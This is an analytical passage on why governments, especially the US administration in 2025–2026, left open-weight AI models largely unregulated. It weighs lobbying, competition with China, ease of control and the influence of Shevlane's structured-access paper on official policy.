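Officials received organised requests to leave open release alone, but the best-known letters from people worried about AI contained no equally specific request to restrict it. In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Neither mentioned published weights. In August 2024 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote in support of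 SB 1047, but that bill covered both open and closed models.

Company lobbying has also weakened rules for closed models. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that earlier drafts of the June 2026 order gave the government 90 days with a new model, while the final text gives it 30. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, industry figures and advisers including David Sacks had lobbied against the earlier draft. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying a release.

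Influential companies sometimes lost. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times called the exemption for open models a setback for Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wanted the government to review both open and closed models. In Europe, Mistral and Aleph Alpha helped lighten the rules but failed to keep models out of the AI Act. Lobbying seems to have shaped the details of these measures more than the basic decision to leave open release largely free, which governments reached even where the lobbyists' main demands failed.

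### Competition with China

In 2023 and 2024, competition with China was at least as good a reason to restrict American weights as to publish them, because American open models were ahead and Chinese laboratories were learning from Llama. Yet the 2025 export rule left published weights uncontrolled. In Brussels, Mistral and its supporters worried about American rivals.

Competition with China explains the 2025 change much better. After DeepSeek's release, withholding American model weights no longer denied China much, and it left customers to build on Chinese models.

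Many American customers used Chinese open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by two committees of the House of Representatives. The report found that in August, 60% of the tokens Americans requested through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different AI models, were for open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure leaves out models that companies run on their own machines, and OpenRouter's customers may not be typical of American businesses. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. Airbnb told the committees that open-weight models gave it "full flexibility", and the maker of the coding tool Cursor had built its own model on Kimi K2.5.

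The committees recommended supporting American open-weight models, tightening chip controls and acting against distillation. Uren agrees with supporting open-weight models but finds the report vague about security. Its warning that ordinary tests might miss problems in a Chinese model would also apply to an American one. The stronger concern is dependence, since American developers may lose the customers who would pay for their next models.

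Competition can explain why the White House promotes American weights, but it is also a reason to restrict Chinese ones, which the administration had not done. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives an unusually direct account of why. Officials were considering making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

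That account rests on unnamed sources, and the proposal may not be adopted. But it suggests that officials were weighing relations with China as well as competition with it. Officials had also told companies about the exemption for open models less than two months before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping. The timing suggests a possible link, though no published account ties the exemption to the meeting.

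### Danger or control?

By 2026 the American government was restricting or reviewing only closed models. These were the strongest models available, so officials may have been regulating them because they were the most dangerous. But closed models are also the easiest to regulate, because one company can change or switch off every copy in use. Telling the two motives apart would require comparing how the government treated an open model and a closed model that were equally dangerous.

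The Commerce Department issued an order against Fable 5 but took no similar step against the open-weight Kimi K2.7, which could do the same hacking task in Anthropic's own tests. The government seems to have regulated what it could control, although officials may not have known the test result when they issued the order.

The August 2026 framework is stronger evidence. By all accounts it exempts open models as a category, so even an open model with the abilities of Mythos would not be reviewed. The government also has greater informal influence over developers of closed models. Executives told Ramkumar that skipping the voluntary review would be risky, particularly if someone later raised safety concerns about a model.

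The administration's next step against China, in November 2026, was to restrict remote access to advanced American chips, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). This access was also something it could control, since data centres can enforce such a rule by closing a customer's account.

The EU is the main counterexample to the idea that governments left open release largely free because it is hard to control. The EU places the same safety duties on the strongest open and closed models. Ease of control therefore explains recent American policy better than government policy in general.

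American law can reach American developers of open models before they release a model, so the sensible case for regulating where a rule will work doesn't justify exempting them.

### How structured access reached officials

When governments did intervene, they often chose some form of controlled access. The clearest link to academic work is in the Commerce Department report, where NTIA quotes Shevlane's 2022 paper. The quotation documents the paper's influence, but only on a list of options for later.

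NTIA also received a practical objection to structured access from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. The center said that academic laboratories had developed most current biological design tools as open models. Many academics lack the time, money and equipment to run an interface for outside users. Structured access is easy for a company that already sells a service, but a government that wanted it for academic biology would probably have to pay for hosting.

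Elsewhere, the link to Shevlane is mostly one of resemblance:

| Document | What resembles structured access or staged release | Evidence of where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce report, 2024 | Government guidelines on who can use which abilities | Cites and quotes Shevlane |
| UK guidance, 2023 | Identity checks, and limited release first | Similar ideas |
| US export rule, 2025 | Spreading models "in a structured, staged manner" | Similar wording; also cites the Commerce report |
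| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Holding back weights at first, as one possible safeguard | Similar ideas |
| US order, June 2026 | Early access for trusted partners | Followed Anthropic's release of Mythos |

Similar wording is weak evidence that officials drew on Shevlane's paper, because they could have found these ideas elsewhere. OpenAI had controlled access to GPT-3 since 2020, before the paper came out, so any official who had dealt with the company could have learned about the practice directly.

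Company practice is the likelier source of the 2026 order. Anthropic had given Mythos to roughly 50 organisations in April, and it announced an expansion to 200 on the day Trump signed. Mondaq credits Mythos and a similar OpenAI model with reshaping the administration's approach. Under the order, officials would help make what had been a company's decision about whom to trust. Shevlane had wanted outside supervision of such decisions, but the order sets no criteria for choosing partners.
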